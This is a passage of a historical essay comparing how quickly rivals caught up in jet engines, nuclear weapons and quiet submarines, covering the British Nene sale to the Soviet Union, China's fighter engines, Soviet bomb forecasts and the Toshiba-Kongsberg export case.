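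## Jet engines, from the first fighters to modern turbofans

Britain and Germany both sent jet fighters into combat in July 1944, so neither had a monopoly on them for more than a few months. Five years later the Soviet Union had an excellent jet fighter in its squadrons, powered by a close copy of an engine Britain had sold it. China began work on a modern fighter engine in the mid-1980s and took more than twenty years to get it into service, although for much of that time it owned Russian engines of the kind it wanted to match. The turbine blades account for much of the difference in how long the two countries took.

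### How a turbojet works

A turbojet drives an aircraft forward by expelling hot gas from the back. Air first enters a compressor, where spinning blades raise its pressure. Fuel then burns in the compressed air inside the combustor. The hot gas turns a turbine, a ring of blades that drives the compressor through a shared shaft. The remaining energy accelerates the gas through a nozzle at the rear.

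Higher pressure makes the engine more efficient. In an ideal engine, the share of the fuel's heat that becomes useful work is 1 − r^(−0.286), where r is the pressure after the compressor divided by the pressure before it. At a ratio of 4, roughly the highest in the mid-1940s, the share is 33 percent. At 30, which is common in modern fighter engines, it is 62 percent. But compression also heats the air, to almost 490°C at a ratio of 30. The gas that reaches the turbine must be far hotter than that, or the fuel adds little energy.

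The turbine blades have to survive this heat while spinning. A 100-gram blade 30 centimetres from the centre of a shaft that turns 12,000 times a minute pulls on its root with about 48,000 times its own weight, or nearly five tonnes. Hot metal under load slowly stretches, a process called creep, until the blade rubs against the casing or breaks. An extra 30°C in the metal can halve a blade's life. An engineer who wants more thrust from an engine of a given size therefore needs better blades or has to accept an engine that wears out quickly.

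### Two inventors and an ally

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. The German physicist Hans von Ohain had the idea independently a few years later, and the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel hired him in 1936. Both men ran engines on the test bench in 1937. Heinkel could also pay for an aircraft, and his He 178 made the first jet flight on 27 August 1939. Whittle's company was short of money for years, and its engine first flew in the Gloster E.28/39 on 15 May 1941.

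The next two jet fighters were the German Me 262, which first flew on jet power alone in July 1942 with engines from a separate team at Junkers, and the British Gloster Meteor, which flew in March 1943. The first British squadron with Meteors went into action in July 1944, according to *Hold on to your shovel, it’s time to clear the snow!*, an article by the Canadian museum organisation Ingenium. A German test unit attacked Allied aircraft with Me 262s in the same month, and a full fighter unit followed in the autumn. The Me 262 was much faster than the Meteor, but its engines lasted only 10 to 25 hours, while the Meteor's could run for about 180 hours between overhauls. Germany was short of nickel and chromium, so Junkers made several hot parts from ordinary steel with a protective coating.

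Britain gave jet technology to the United States as a gift. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army's air forces, learned of Whittle's engine on a visit to Britain in the spring of 1941 and asked for it. That October, Britain sent an engine, a set of drawings and some of Whittle's engineers, and General Electric began to build its own version. With this help, American industry went from almost nothing to a flying jet in twelve months, although that first jet, the Bell XP-59A, was no faster than a good propeller fighter.

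### The Nene sale

Rolls-Royce designed and built its Nene engine in about five months and first ran it on 27 October 1944, according to *Rolls-Royce Engines* in Grace's Guide. The Nene produced 5,000 pounds of thrust, two and a half times as much as each of the Me 262's engines.

The Soviet Union had nothing comparable. Its leading jet designer, Arkhip Lyulka, had begun work before the war, but the German invasion interrupted it. In 1945 Soviet forces captured German engines and the factories that made them, and Soviet plants put two types into production. The first Soviet jet fighters, the MiG-9 and Yak-15, both flew with German engines on 24 April 1946. That October the Soviet authorities moved more than 2,000 German specialists east, including engine teams from Junkers and BMW. The German engines gave Soviet pilots and factories an early start with jets, but they were too weak for the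 next fighter Soviet designers wanted to build.

Soviet officials therefore proposed to buy engines from Britain. Stalin supposedly asked what fool would sell his secrets, but when the engine designer Viktor Klimov visited in 1946, he found the Labour government willing. The National Interest's *How a British Turbojet Allowed Russia's MiG-15 to Fight the Air Force* gives two reasons: Britain was struggling to repay the United States for wartime equipment, and the trade minister, Stafford Cripps, had not grasped how tense relations with Moscow were becoming. Hansard (1948), the record of British parliamentary debates, gives a more bureaucratic official explanation. A junior supply minister said that the Nene had moved to the "open" list in the normal way, and that refusing an export licence would have gone against general policy. The National Interest adds that the buyers had to promise not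 to use the engines for military purposes. The minister's defence did not rely on any such promise, which Britain could not have enforced anyway.

The government licensed the sale of 55 engines, 25 Nenes and 30 of the smaller Derwent V, the supply minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1951). According to Hansard, Rolls-Royce sold them with the usual spare parts under contracts of August 1946 and March 1947. Deliveries ran from December 1946 to January 1948. Hansard also records that two Soviet inspectors checked the final assembly, testing and packing in 1947, so they had official access to the end of the production line but not to the foundries and forges. Flight International reports a later minister's figure of 35 Nenes, and Grace's Guide describes the 25 as a goodwill gift, but the signed contracts and the total of 55, which ministers gave repeatedly, are better evidence.

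Soviet factories copied the Nene as the RD-45 and the Derwent as the RD-500. Klimov's designers enlarged the Nene's combustion chambers and turbine to make the VK-1, which had almost a fifth more thrust. The MiG-15 prototype first flew on 30 December 1947 with a Nene from Rolls-Royce, a year after deliveries began. By November 1950 MiG-15s were fighting over Korea. One of their opponents, the US Navy's Grumman Panther, used a version of the Nene that the American firm Pratt & Whitney built under licence. In March 1951 the Conservative MP Fitzroy Maclean called the sale of the engines "a blunder of the first order".

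### How much time the sale saved

A Conservative minister, R. A. Low, later told Parliament that Britain had been about five years ahead in jet engines in 1946. He said that by October 1949 the MiG-15 had reached Soviet squadrons, and factories were producing an almost exact copy of the Nene in quantity. According to Flight International, the Minister of Supply said the sale had cut the British lead by about two years. Both men belonged to the party that had attacked the sale, so they had a motive to exaggerate the damage.

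A rough calculation, however, gives a similar answer. If Soviet designers were five years behind, they would have had an engine like the Nene on the test bench in late 1949, five years after the Nene first ran. With two more years for production and training, a fighter using it would have reached squadrons in late 1951, two years later than the MiG-15 did. Lyulka's work fits this estimate. His AL-5, which was much more powerful than the Nene, first flew in a fighter in February 1951 but was still unreliable. The sale therefore probably saved two to three years, including the first winter of the Korean War. Without the sale, Soviet pilots would probably have met American jets in aircraft with weaker, German-derived engines.

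### What changed with the turbofan

Soviet engineers could copy the Nene quickly partly because it was simple. Its compressor was a single wheel that flung air outward, and its turbine had one ring of solid blades. A good factory of the 1940s could make most of the engine, but copying it still required metallurgists who could reproduce a heat-resistant nickel alloy.

Modern fighters use turbofans. A fan at the front sends part of the air through the core and the rest around it, which saves fuel. An afterburner can burn more fuel in the exhaust for short bursts of extra thrust. The core has to be small and very hot. In the best engines, gas enters the turbine several hundred degrees above the melting point of the blades. The blades survive because cooler air from the compressor flows through channels inside them and out through tiny holes, and because a ceramic coating insulates their surface.

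The best blades are also single crystals. Molten metal normally sets as many small crystals. At high temperatures these slide against each other, and cracks start along their boundaries. To avoid these boundaries, a foundry lowers the mould slowly out of a furnace so that the metal sets from the bottom up. A narrow spiral passage at the base lets only one crystal grow into the blade. If the temperature or speed is slightly wrong, a second crystal forms and the blade has to be scrapped. Pratt & Whitney put the first such blades into airline service in 1982.

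A rival who cuts up a captured blade can analyse the alloy and map the cooling channels, but cannot see how fast the foundry lowered the mould, how it detected defects or how many blades it threw away. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and the engines must be very reliable. The Gillis point out in The Diplomat that even a 0.1 percent probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

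### China and the Spey

In 1975, a factory in Xian, China, bought a licence to make the Rolls-Royce Spey, a British fighter turbofan of the 1960s. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China’s Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) reports that the factory also bought advanced machine tools and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for training, which was far more help than Klimov had received. But the factory agreed to assemble only ten engines, six of them from British kits. Its managers believed they could copy the engine by taking a few samples apart. They kept the visiting Rolls-Royce advisers out of the production halls and questioned them at their hotels. The advisers were baffled, because they thought a factory learned to make engines by making a lot of them.

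The plan failed, and in the late 1990s China instead set up a joint factory with Rolls-Royce to make parts for civilian engines. China bought 90 reconditioned Speys in 2001, and its own version of the engine, the WS-9, went into serial production in the late 2000s, more than thirty years after the licence.

Cheung and colleagues put much of the blame on politics and money. Chinese leaders prioritized nuclear weapons and missiles, the Cultural Revolution disrupted research, and spending on one important earlier engine was only 5 percent of that on a comparable Western programme. The Soviet Union treated jet engines as urgent, so comparing the Nene with the Spey exaggerates how much harder the Spey was to copy.

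China's experience with the Russian Su-27 fighter is a fairer test, because the same industry tried to copy the airframe and match the engine in the same period. Russia agreed to let China assemble 200 Su-27s from kits. In *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, Lewis (2014) told a US congressional commission that China revealed its own J-11 halfway through, and that it looked exactly like the Su-27. China owned many of the Su-27's AL-31 engines, and Russia had agreed to build a plant there to repair them, yet in 2014 Lewis still described China as struggling to build a modern jet engine, despite decades of investment and a large espionage campaign.

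### The WS-10 and WS-15

China's counterpart to the AL-31 was the WS-10, or Taihang. Work began in the mid-1980s, and the designers reportedly drew on the core of the CFM56, an American-French airliner engine that China had bought. The government first named the WS-10 in public in 2006, and it entered regular service in the twin-engine J-11B around 2010. Early WS-10s reportedly needed an overhaul after about 30 hours, compared with 400 for the AL-31. The air force waited until around 2020 to put the engine into a single-engine fighter, the J-10C, because an engine failure in a single-engine aircraft usually means losing the aircraft.

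Progress has been faster since then, and China no longer depends on Russia for its main fighter engines. The J-20 stealth fighter appeared in public with Chinese engines in 2021 (Li, *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A*, 2026). The carrier-based J-15T also now uses Chinese engines instead of Russian ones (Lenta.ru, *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили*, 2026).

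China has been developing a more ambitious engine, the WS-15, since the 1990s. Prototypes reportedly produced at least 36,000 pounds of thrust, with a goal of 40,000, while the best versions of the WS-10 reach 32,000 to 35,000. The WS-15 is meant to let the J-20 fly faster than sound for long periods without an afterburner. It reportedly first flew in a J-20A, the newest single-seat version, in 2023. But Newdick (2026), in *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, identified two J-20As at an air show in Zhuhai in early December 2026, and both had WS-10 engines. Newdick suggests that the WS-15 may still have problems, or that the air force may consider the latest WS-10 good enough.

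Days later, the state engine company displayed a new fighter engine called Tianshan at the same show. It has single-crystal blades, and Chinese state television reported that fighters already carry it, according to *China's new-generation high-thrust Tianshan turbofan engine reaches internationally advanced standards* (Liang, 2026). Officials had not confirmed which fighters, so it is unclear whether Tianshan is the public name of the WS-15. China has clearly built such an engine, but it is uncertain how many are in squadrons and how long they last.

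Better funding since the 2000s has helped China catch up, but the WS-15 has still taken about thirty years. How long it takes to catch up also depends on the rival. The American F-15, with the first of the modern high-thrust fighter turbofans, joined its first combat wing in 1976. The Soviet Union, which had designed jet engines since the 1940s, had a comparable engine in service in the MiG-29 by 1983, seven years later, while China needed about 34 years. Only a handful of firms can make the best jet engines today, although almost any industrial power could build a jet engine within a few years of 1944.

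The turbofan figures below compare China with the United States on engines that let a stealth fighter cruise faster than sound without an afterburner. The American F-22 entered service with such engines in December 2005. Li cites one Chinese commentator who says the J-20's earlier Chinese engines also gave it this ability, which would shorten the gaps.

| Interval | First jets | Modern turbofans (United States and China) |
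|---|---|---|
| Test gap | 1 year and 9 months, from the German flight of August 1939 to the British one of May 1941 | About 33 years, from American prototypes in 1990 to the WS-15's reported flight in 2023; about 31 or less if the earlier J-20 engines count |
| Service gap | A few months at most between Britain and Germany; about 3 years for the Soviet Union, which had jets with German-type engines in squadrons in 1947 | At most 21 years if squadrons already fly the new engine, and longer if not; about 16 if the J-20 engines of 2021 count |
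| Parity gap | About 5 years for the Soviet Union, from July 1944 to the MiG-15 squadrons of October 1949 | At least 21 years, with no proof yet of comparable numbers and engine life |
| Countermeasure gap | Less than a year; from autumn 1944 Allied fighters attacked Me 262s as they took off and landed | Not applicable, because a rival counters the aircraft and not its engine |

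## Atomic and thermonuclear weapons

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Measured between these tests, the American monopoly lasted four years, one month and 13 days. A second monopoly began with the first American hydrogen bomb test in November 1952 and lasted either nine months or three years, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb.

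### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

American officials began estimating how long their nuclear monopoly would last before they had built a bomb. In autumn 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the country's wartime research, wrote that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years. In spring 1945 General Leslie Groves, who led the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, said it would take twenty years. Both estimates come from the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. Most of the later forecasts below are from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and the CIA's are from Steury (2005), *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

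| Forecaster | Made in | Implied date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | Autumn 1944 | 1947–48 | 1 to 2 years too early |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years too late |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Late 1947 | Almost 2 years too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
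| CIA (then the Central Intelligence Group) | October 1946 | 1950–53 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | Spring 1948 | 1952 or later | At least 2½ years too late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 | Almost 4 years too late |

Six of the eight forecasts predicted the first Soviet atomic bomb too late. Bush and Conant were the most accurate if they meant three or four years from the start of a serious effort. Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and nine days later.

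Gordin points out that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer forecasts. Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust had bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium. He had also asked the companies that built his factories for estimates, which Houghton (2014) found in the archives for *Industrial Hubris*. The president of DuPont thought the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant, even with the basic plans. A Union Carbide executive estimated at least ten years for a uranium enrichment plant. In 1948 Groves told the public that the Soviet Union would have been a decade away from a bomb even with complete blueprints, and he emphasized the size of the enrichment plants. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so it did not require enrichment plants.

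CIA analysts made a related mistake. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. Total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. The only known use for that much calcium of such purity was making uranium metal, and the shipments implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts rejected this figure because it exceeded their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves, which rested on prewar geological surveys. According to Steury, they still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb five days before the Soviet test. According to Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, they gave the same date again more than three weeks after the test.

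The agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months", according to the National Security Archive. That is roughly true of the earliest date his analysts thought possible, mid-1950, but not of the date they thought most likely.

Many forecasters never specified what they were forecasting. Vandenberg wrote that the Soviet Union could "work out this atom science" in two years, which requires less than testing a bomb. Gordin notes that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still giving the same estimate in 1949. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, instead expected a bomb too soon. His first schedule called for one in 1947, so his superiors regarded the 1949 test as late.

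### Why fissile material was the slow step

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, either uranium-235 or plutonium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. The rest is chemically identical to it, so a factory has to separate the two by their tiny difference in mass. Plutonium is easier to separate, but a state first has to make it in a nuclear reactor. In the 1940s, a graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes of uranium.

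The Manhattan Project's budget reflects the difficulty of producing fissile material. According to Ord, 60 percent of the money went to the uranium-enrichment complex at Oak Ridge, 20 percent to the plutonium plant at Hanford, and 4 percent to Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs.

In 1943 Soviet scientists had only a couple of tonnes of uranium. The United States tried to keep them short of it by buying up ore, bombing a German uranium plant in the future Soviet zone, and removing 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from that zone before its troops withdrew. A Soviet search team found another 100 tons hidden in a German town. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the person who found it recalled Kurchatov saying this had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. American troops had taken ten times as much,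 so denying the Soviets uranium may have delayed their bomb by a year or more.

A shortage of uranium could not delay the Soviet bomb indefinitely, because uranium is fairly common and few people had looked for it before the war. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the Ore Mountains of eastern Germany, and others turned up in Central Asia. By 1951 the Soviet programme occupied over 600,000 people, about half of them in mining and prospecting, compared with 125,000 in the Manhattan Project at its peak. Many of the Soviet construction workers were prisoners, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

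The experimental reactor started in December 1946 and the first production reactor in June 1948. Chemists had the first plutonium metal in mid-1949, and the test followed within months. Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

### What spies, publications and captured Germans contributed

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that the atomic bomb worked. Until then, any government that paid for a bomb programme risked spending a fortune on nothing. Six days after the bombing, the US government published the Smyth Report, an account of how it had made plutonium and separated uranium. The report left out implosion, the method of detonating a plutonium bomb by compressing the plutonium with explosives. Its editors also removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the second edition, but Soviet readers noticed the omission when they compared the two editions line by line.

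Soviet agents had supplied much of this already. In 1941 a British official, John Cairncross, passed on a summary of Britain's finding that a bomb was feasible. In 1943 Kurchatov learned from other reports that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium, neither of which his team had worked out. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb in detail in 1945. Kurchatov's deputy, Yulii Khariton, told Holloway that the Soviet team copied the American design because it was under pressure to be quick. The team still had to check everything, in case Fuchs was wrong or the information was a trap.

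Estimates of the time saved vary. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reports a saving of about two years, and Ord gives one to two. The Carnegie Corporation (1995) summarizes Holloway's view as "months or even years".

Knowing the bomb's design early saved no time while Kurchatov was still waiting for plutonium. But plutonium from a reactor has a defect that rules out the simplest kind of bomb, and Soviet scientists had too little plutonium to discover this themselves until about 1948. The Americans discovered it in 1944 and needed about a year to make implosion work. A Soviet team that discovered it in 1948 and worked as fast would have tested a bomb in late 1949 or 1950, while a slower team might have needed until 1951. Knowing the design early therefore seems likely to have saved about one year, and possibly two.

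About 200 German specialists also went to the Soviet Union, some against their will. Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the German programme, ran the plant that made it for the Soviet reactors. He received the Soviet Union's highest honour after the 1949 test. Most of the others worked on enrichment, which contributed nothing to the first bomb. Pavel Oleynikov, a Russian weapons scientist quoted in The Moscow Times (2019), concluded that the Germans sped up the work but that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without them.

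### What counts as a hydrogen bomb

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms, and its practical limit is several hundred kilotons (a kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT). Fusion, which joins light atoms, can release much more energy, but the fuel must get so hot that only a fission explosion can ignite it. In a true thermonuclear weapon, a fission explosion sets off a separate second stage, which designers can make large enough to yield many megatons (millions of tons of TNT).

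The United States tested a two-stage device that yielded about 10 megatons on 1 November 1952. On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a device that layered fission and fusion material in one assembly. It yielded 400 kilotons, mostly from fission, and designers could not have scaled the design up much further. The first Soviet two-stage bomb followed on 22 November 1955 and yielded 1.6 megatons.

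The American lead was therefore about 9 months if the layered device counts and about 36 if it does not. Writers have used both figures, often without mentioning the choice. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes the CIA's historians as writing of "a scant nine months", while Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* puts the American lead at more than three years. The longer figure compares devices of the same kind, but it overstates the American lead in usable weapons, because the 1952 device was a refrigerated installation weighing about 80 tons, which no bomber could carry. Counting from the first American test of a design that could become a usable bomb, in March 1954, reduces the lead to 21 months. The Soviet Union dropped its 1955 bomb from an aircraft, six months before the United States first did so with a thermonuclear bomb.

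Spies gave the Soviet Union little help this time. Fuchs had attended a meeting about the hydrogen bomb in 1946, but the ideas he reported from it were misleading, according to the physicist Rudolf Peierls in The New York Review of Books. The Fuchs case may have helped the American programme more. He confessed in January 1950, four days before President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, and the case definitely influenced Truman's next decision on the bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The second monopoly was nevertheless shorter than the first by any of these measures. By 1952 the Soviet Union already had the reactors, laboratories and staff that it had lacked in 1945.

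### Britain, France and China

| | First fission test | First thermonuclear test | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 88 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 (layered device: August 1953) | 75 (47) |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 61 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 102 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 32 |

Britain's experience shows that design knowledge was of little use without fissile material. Around twenty members of its wartime mission, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos and came home knowing how the bomb worked. A 1946 American law then cut off cooperation, so Britain had to build its own reactors, and it tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union. The date when it acquired thermonuclear weapons is also debatable, because a two-stage device tested in May 1957 worked but yielded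 well under a megaton.

China went from fission to fusion in 32 months, faster than any other country. It had Soviet technical help until about 1960, and its theorists began work on fusion several years before the first fission test. France took more than three times as long. Its designers pursued other approaches until 1967, when a British scientist reportedly confirmed the right one, and its enrichment plant did not begin to deliver weapons-grade uranium until that year. Starting later, when the weapon is known to be possible, does not by itself make a country develop it faster.

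### A monopoly without domination

James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, argued in 1945 that the American atomic monopoly would make the Soviet Union more manageable. But while it lasted, Soviet-backed communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 until May 1949.

One reason is that it had very few bombs, as figures the US government later declassified show.

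| Year | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bombs | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 | 299 |

Crews needed about two days to assemble each of the early bombs by hand. The Strategic Air Command's few atomic bombers were slow propeller aircraft that needed overseas bases to reach Soviet cities. In its 1949 study, the Harmon committee expected an atomic offensive to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but doubted that it would make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet divisions heavily outnumbered Western ones in Europe and could have advanced to the Atlantic in the meantime.

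American leaders were also reluctant to use the bomb again. During the Berlin blockade in 1948, Truman refused to transfer the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the military. Stalin did not expect a war soon, but he feared that Washington would use the bomb to dictate the postwar settlement, so he refused to look intimidated. Holloway thinks this made him less willing to compromise, which would mean that the monopoly made Soviet policy harder to influence.

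The American advantage was greatest after the monopoly had ended. By 1955 the United States had about 2,400 warheads and the Soviet Union perhaps 200. An American government that wanted to exploit this lead would have had far more weapons than in 1947, but it would also have had to expect some retaliation.

Some Americans wanted to act before the monopoly ended. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly power's capacity to make atomic weapons before that power became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped develop the plutonium bomb, reportedly favoured an early attack on the Soviet Union because he thought nuclear war was otherwise inevitable.

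Opponents of preventive war objected that it would kill millions of people in a country that had not attacked. They also had practical objections. The American stockpile was small, Western Europe was exposed, and American planners did not know where much of the Soviet programme was. The CIA had no agents on Soviet soil, according to Gordin. In April 1950 an official review, NSC 68, called for massive military spending, partly in response to the Soviet test, but it rejected preventive war. When the head of the Air War College publicly advocated preventive war that September, the air force suspended him.

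Von Neumann's argument depended on the premise that war was inevitable, but the Cold War ended without one. His defenders can reply that the world was lucky, but they would need to show that the later risk was high enough to justify a certain catastrophe in the late 1940s, and that an attack with a few dozen bombs would have stopped the Soviet programme for good. The second claim is especially doubtful, because the Soviet Union would still have had its scientists and uranium, and a much stronger motive to build weapons.

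### Why only nine states have the bomb

The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public since 1945, but only the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have them. In 1946 Bethe and Seitz considered how the Soviet Union, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland might each build nuclear weapons, but only the first three did.

Obtaining fissile material remains the main technical obstacle to building nuclear weapons. Enrichment plants and reactors need specialized equipment, which exporting countries control, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 inspectors check that member states do not divert material to weapons. These controls have worked better than the attempt to corner uranium ore, since the equipment is much rarer than the ore. However, enrichment has become easier. Modern centrifuges are about 50 times as efficient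 as the enrichment methods of the 1940s, and Pakistan built its plant with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

Many states that could build a bomb have chosen not to. Germany and Japan rely on American protection, and Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The small number of nuclear states is therefore a result of policy as well as the difficulty of the technology.

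The intervals below compare the United States with the Soviet Union. Both sides' early deployments are hard to date, so the service gaps are minimum figures.

| Interval | Atomic bomb | Thermonuclear bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Test gap | 4 years and 1 month, from July 1945 to August 1949 | About 9 months if the layered device of August 1953 counts; about 36 months if only the two-stage bomb of November 1955 does |
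| Service gap | About 6 years or more, from August 1945 to at least October 1951, when a Soviet bomber first dropped a live atomic bomb in a test | At least a year and a half for two-stage bombs, which American bombers had in 1954 and the Soviet Union first tested in November 1955 |
| Parity gap | About 25 to 33 years, from 1945 to around 1970 if long-range missiles are the measure, or to 1978 if total warheads are | About 16 to 24 years, from 1954 to the same two dates |
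| Countermeasure gap | More than 81 years since Hiroshima, with no defence that could stop a large attack | Not yet started, because no state has used one in war |

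## Quiet submarines and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sales

From the early 1960s to the mid-1980s, American nuclear submarines were so much quieter than Soviet ones that their crews could usually hear a Soviet submarine long before its crew could hear them. In 1987 US officials accused Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk of helping to end this lead by selling the Soviet Union equipment for cutting propellers. The sales broke both countries' export rules, but Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter several years before the equipment arrived.

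### How navies hear submarines

Light and radar barely penetrate seawater, so navies find submerged submarines mainly by sound. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but the pulse also warns the target that someone is looking for it. Passive sonar only listens. In the 1950s the US Navy began laying long lines of microphones on the seabed. This network, called SOSUS, could detect a loud submarine across an entire ocean basin in good conditions. American devices in Bermuda reportedly tracked a fast Soviet Alfa-class submarine as it ran through the Norwegian Sea in 1980, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The contest for undersea supremacy*.

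A submarine's pumps, turbines and gears shake its hull, each at its own steady pitch, and water rushing past the hull adds a broad hiss. The propeller makes noise in two ways. A fast blade lowers the pressure around it until the water forms bubbles that collapse loudly, which is called cavitation. Each blade also makes a low beat as it passes through the uneven wake behind the rudder and fins. A seven-bladed propeller turning once a second beats seven times a second, and sound that low travels very far.

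Submarine noise is measured in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which a boat 20 decibels quieter gives off one hundredth of the sound power. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its level at r metres is the level at one metre minus 20 × log₁₀(r). Suppose a listener needs 60 decibels to pick a boat out of the background. The listener can then detect a 150-decibel boat up to about 32 kilometres away, and a 130-decibel boat up to 3.2 kilometres away. Each listener covers one hundredth of the area against the quieter boat, so a navy would need about 100 times as many listeners to watch the same sea. Where layers in the ocean trap sound, it fades more slowly with distance, so the same 20-decibel reduction cuts the range even more.

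Designers have to quiet all of a submarine's noise sources together. If the propeller makes half of the noise, silencing it lowers the total by only 3 decibels and leaves 71 percent of the detection range. A 20-decibel improvement requires removing 99 percent of the noise, at least at the frequencies an enemy listens to.

### The American lead

The US Navy's first quiet nuclear submarines were Tullibee and Thresher, which entered service in 1960 and 1961. Tullibee had an electric drive, so it needed no reduction gears, which were among the loudest parts of earlier boats. Thresher's designers mounted the machinery on a raft, a platform with flexible supports that kept most of the vibration from reaching the hull. The raft made the submarine bigger, slower and more expensive, and the pipes that brought in seawater had to bend while withstanding great pressure. Later improvements included smoother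 pumps, more precisely cut gears and propellers with long, curved blades. A curved blade enters the uneven wake gradually, which reduces the propeller's rhythmic noise.

The science of quieting submarines was not secret. Robert Morse, the navy's head of research, told Congress in 1965 that there was "no real magic" in it and that the Soviet Union would eventually do the same. The hard part was quality control. Gurnard, a submarine of the later Sturgeon class, was well designed but surprisingly noisy because its suppliers had delivered many slightly imperfect parts and the shipyard had not checked them well enough.

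American experts expected quiet Soviet submarines much too early. They predicted the Delta class would be quiet in 1976, and one official later admitted they "lost a lot of credibility" when it was not. Then they underestimated the Victor III class, which entered service in 1978. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy, told the Senate in 1984 that the Victor III was quieter than the navy had thought. The Akula class, which followed in the mid-1980s, was about as quiet as many American submarines then at sea. Miasnikov, in *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces*, writes that attack submarines of this generation have no sharp tones above 200 hertz, which left listeners with only the lowest frequencies.

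### The sales to Leningrad

Western governments tried to keep advanced machinery from the Soviet Union through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in Paris in 1950. By the 1980s its members were the United States, 14 other NATO countries and Japan. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes it as a gentlemen's agreement. Members agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods, but each government issued its own licences, and CoCom could not punish a member that ignored the lists. It had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

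The lists covered milling machines with more than two axes. A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating tool, and its axes are the independent directions in which it can move the tool or the workpiece. A twisted propeller blade requires several axes. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, to find such machines. Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics company Toshiba owned just over half the shares.

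According to Wrubel, the parties signed five contracts in 1981. In the first, Tekmashimport bought four milling machines through a Japanese export broker, with five years of service and spare parts. In the next two, a trading division of Kongsberg, a state-owned arms maker, agreed to supply the numerical controllers, the computers that guide the cutting. The last two covered Wako Koeki's finder's fees. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts the price of the four machines at $17.4 million. Each machine had nine axes, stood two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across.

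Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was selling a simpler two-axis model to an electricity utility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg made a similar claim in Norway. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* reports that the companies also altered the machines to match the paperwork, and that Kongsberg's employees converted them back in Leningrad. This shipment left in 1983. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sent four smaller five-axis machines worth $10.7 million, which it described as drilling machines.

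Kazuo Kumagai, who ran Wako Koeki's Moscow office, interpreted for Toshiba's technicians when they installed two of the machines at the Baltic Shipyard. He recalled that Soviet technicians watched the work by day, repeated it nearby at night and came back exhausted in the morning. He believed they were installing the other two machines at a neighbouring yard that built submarines.

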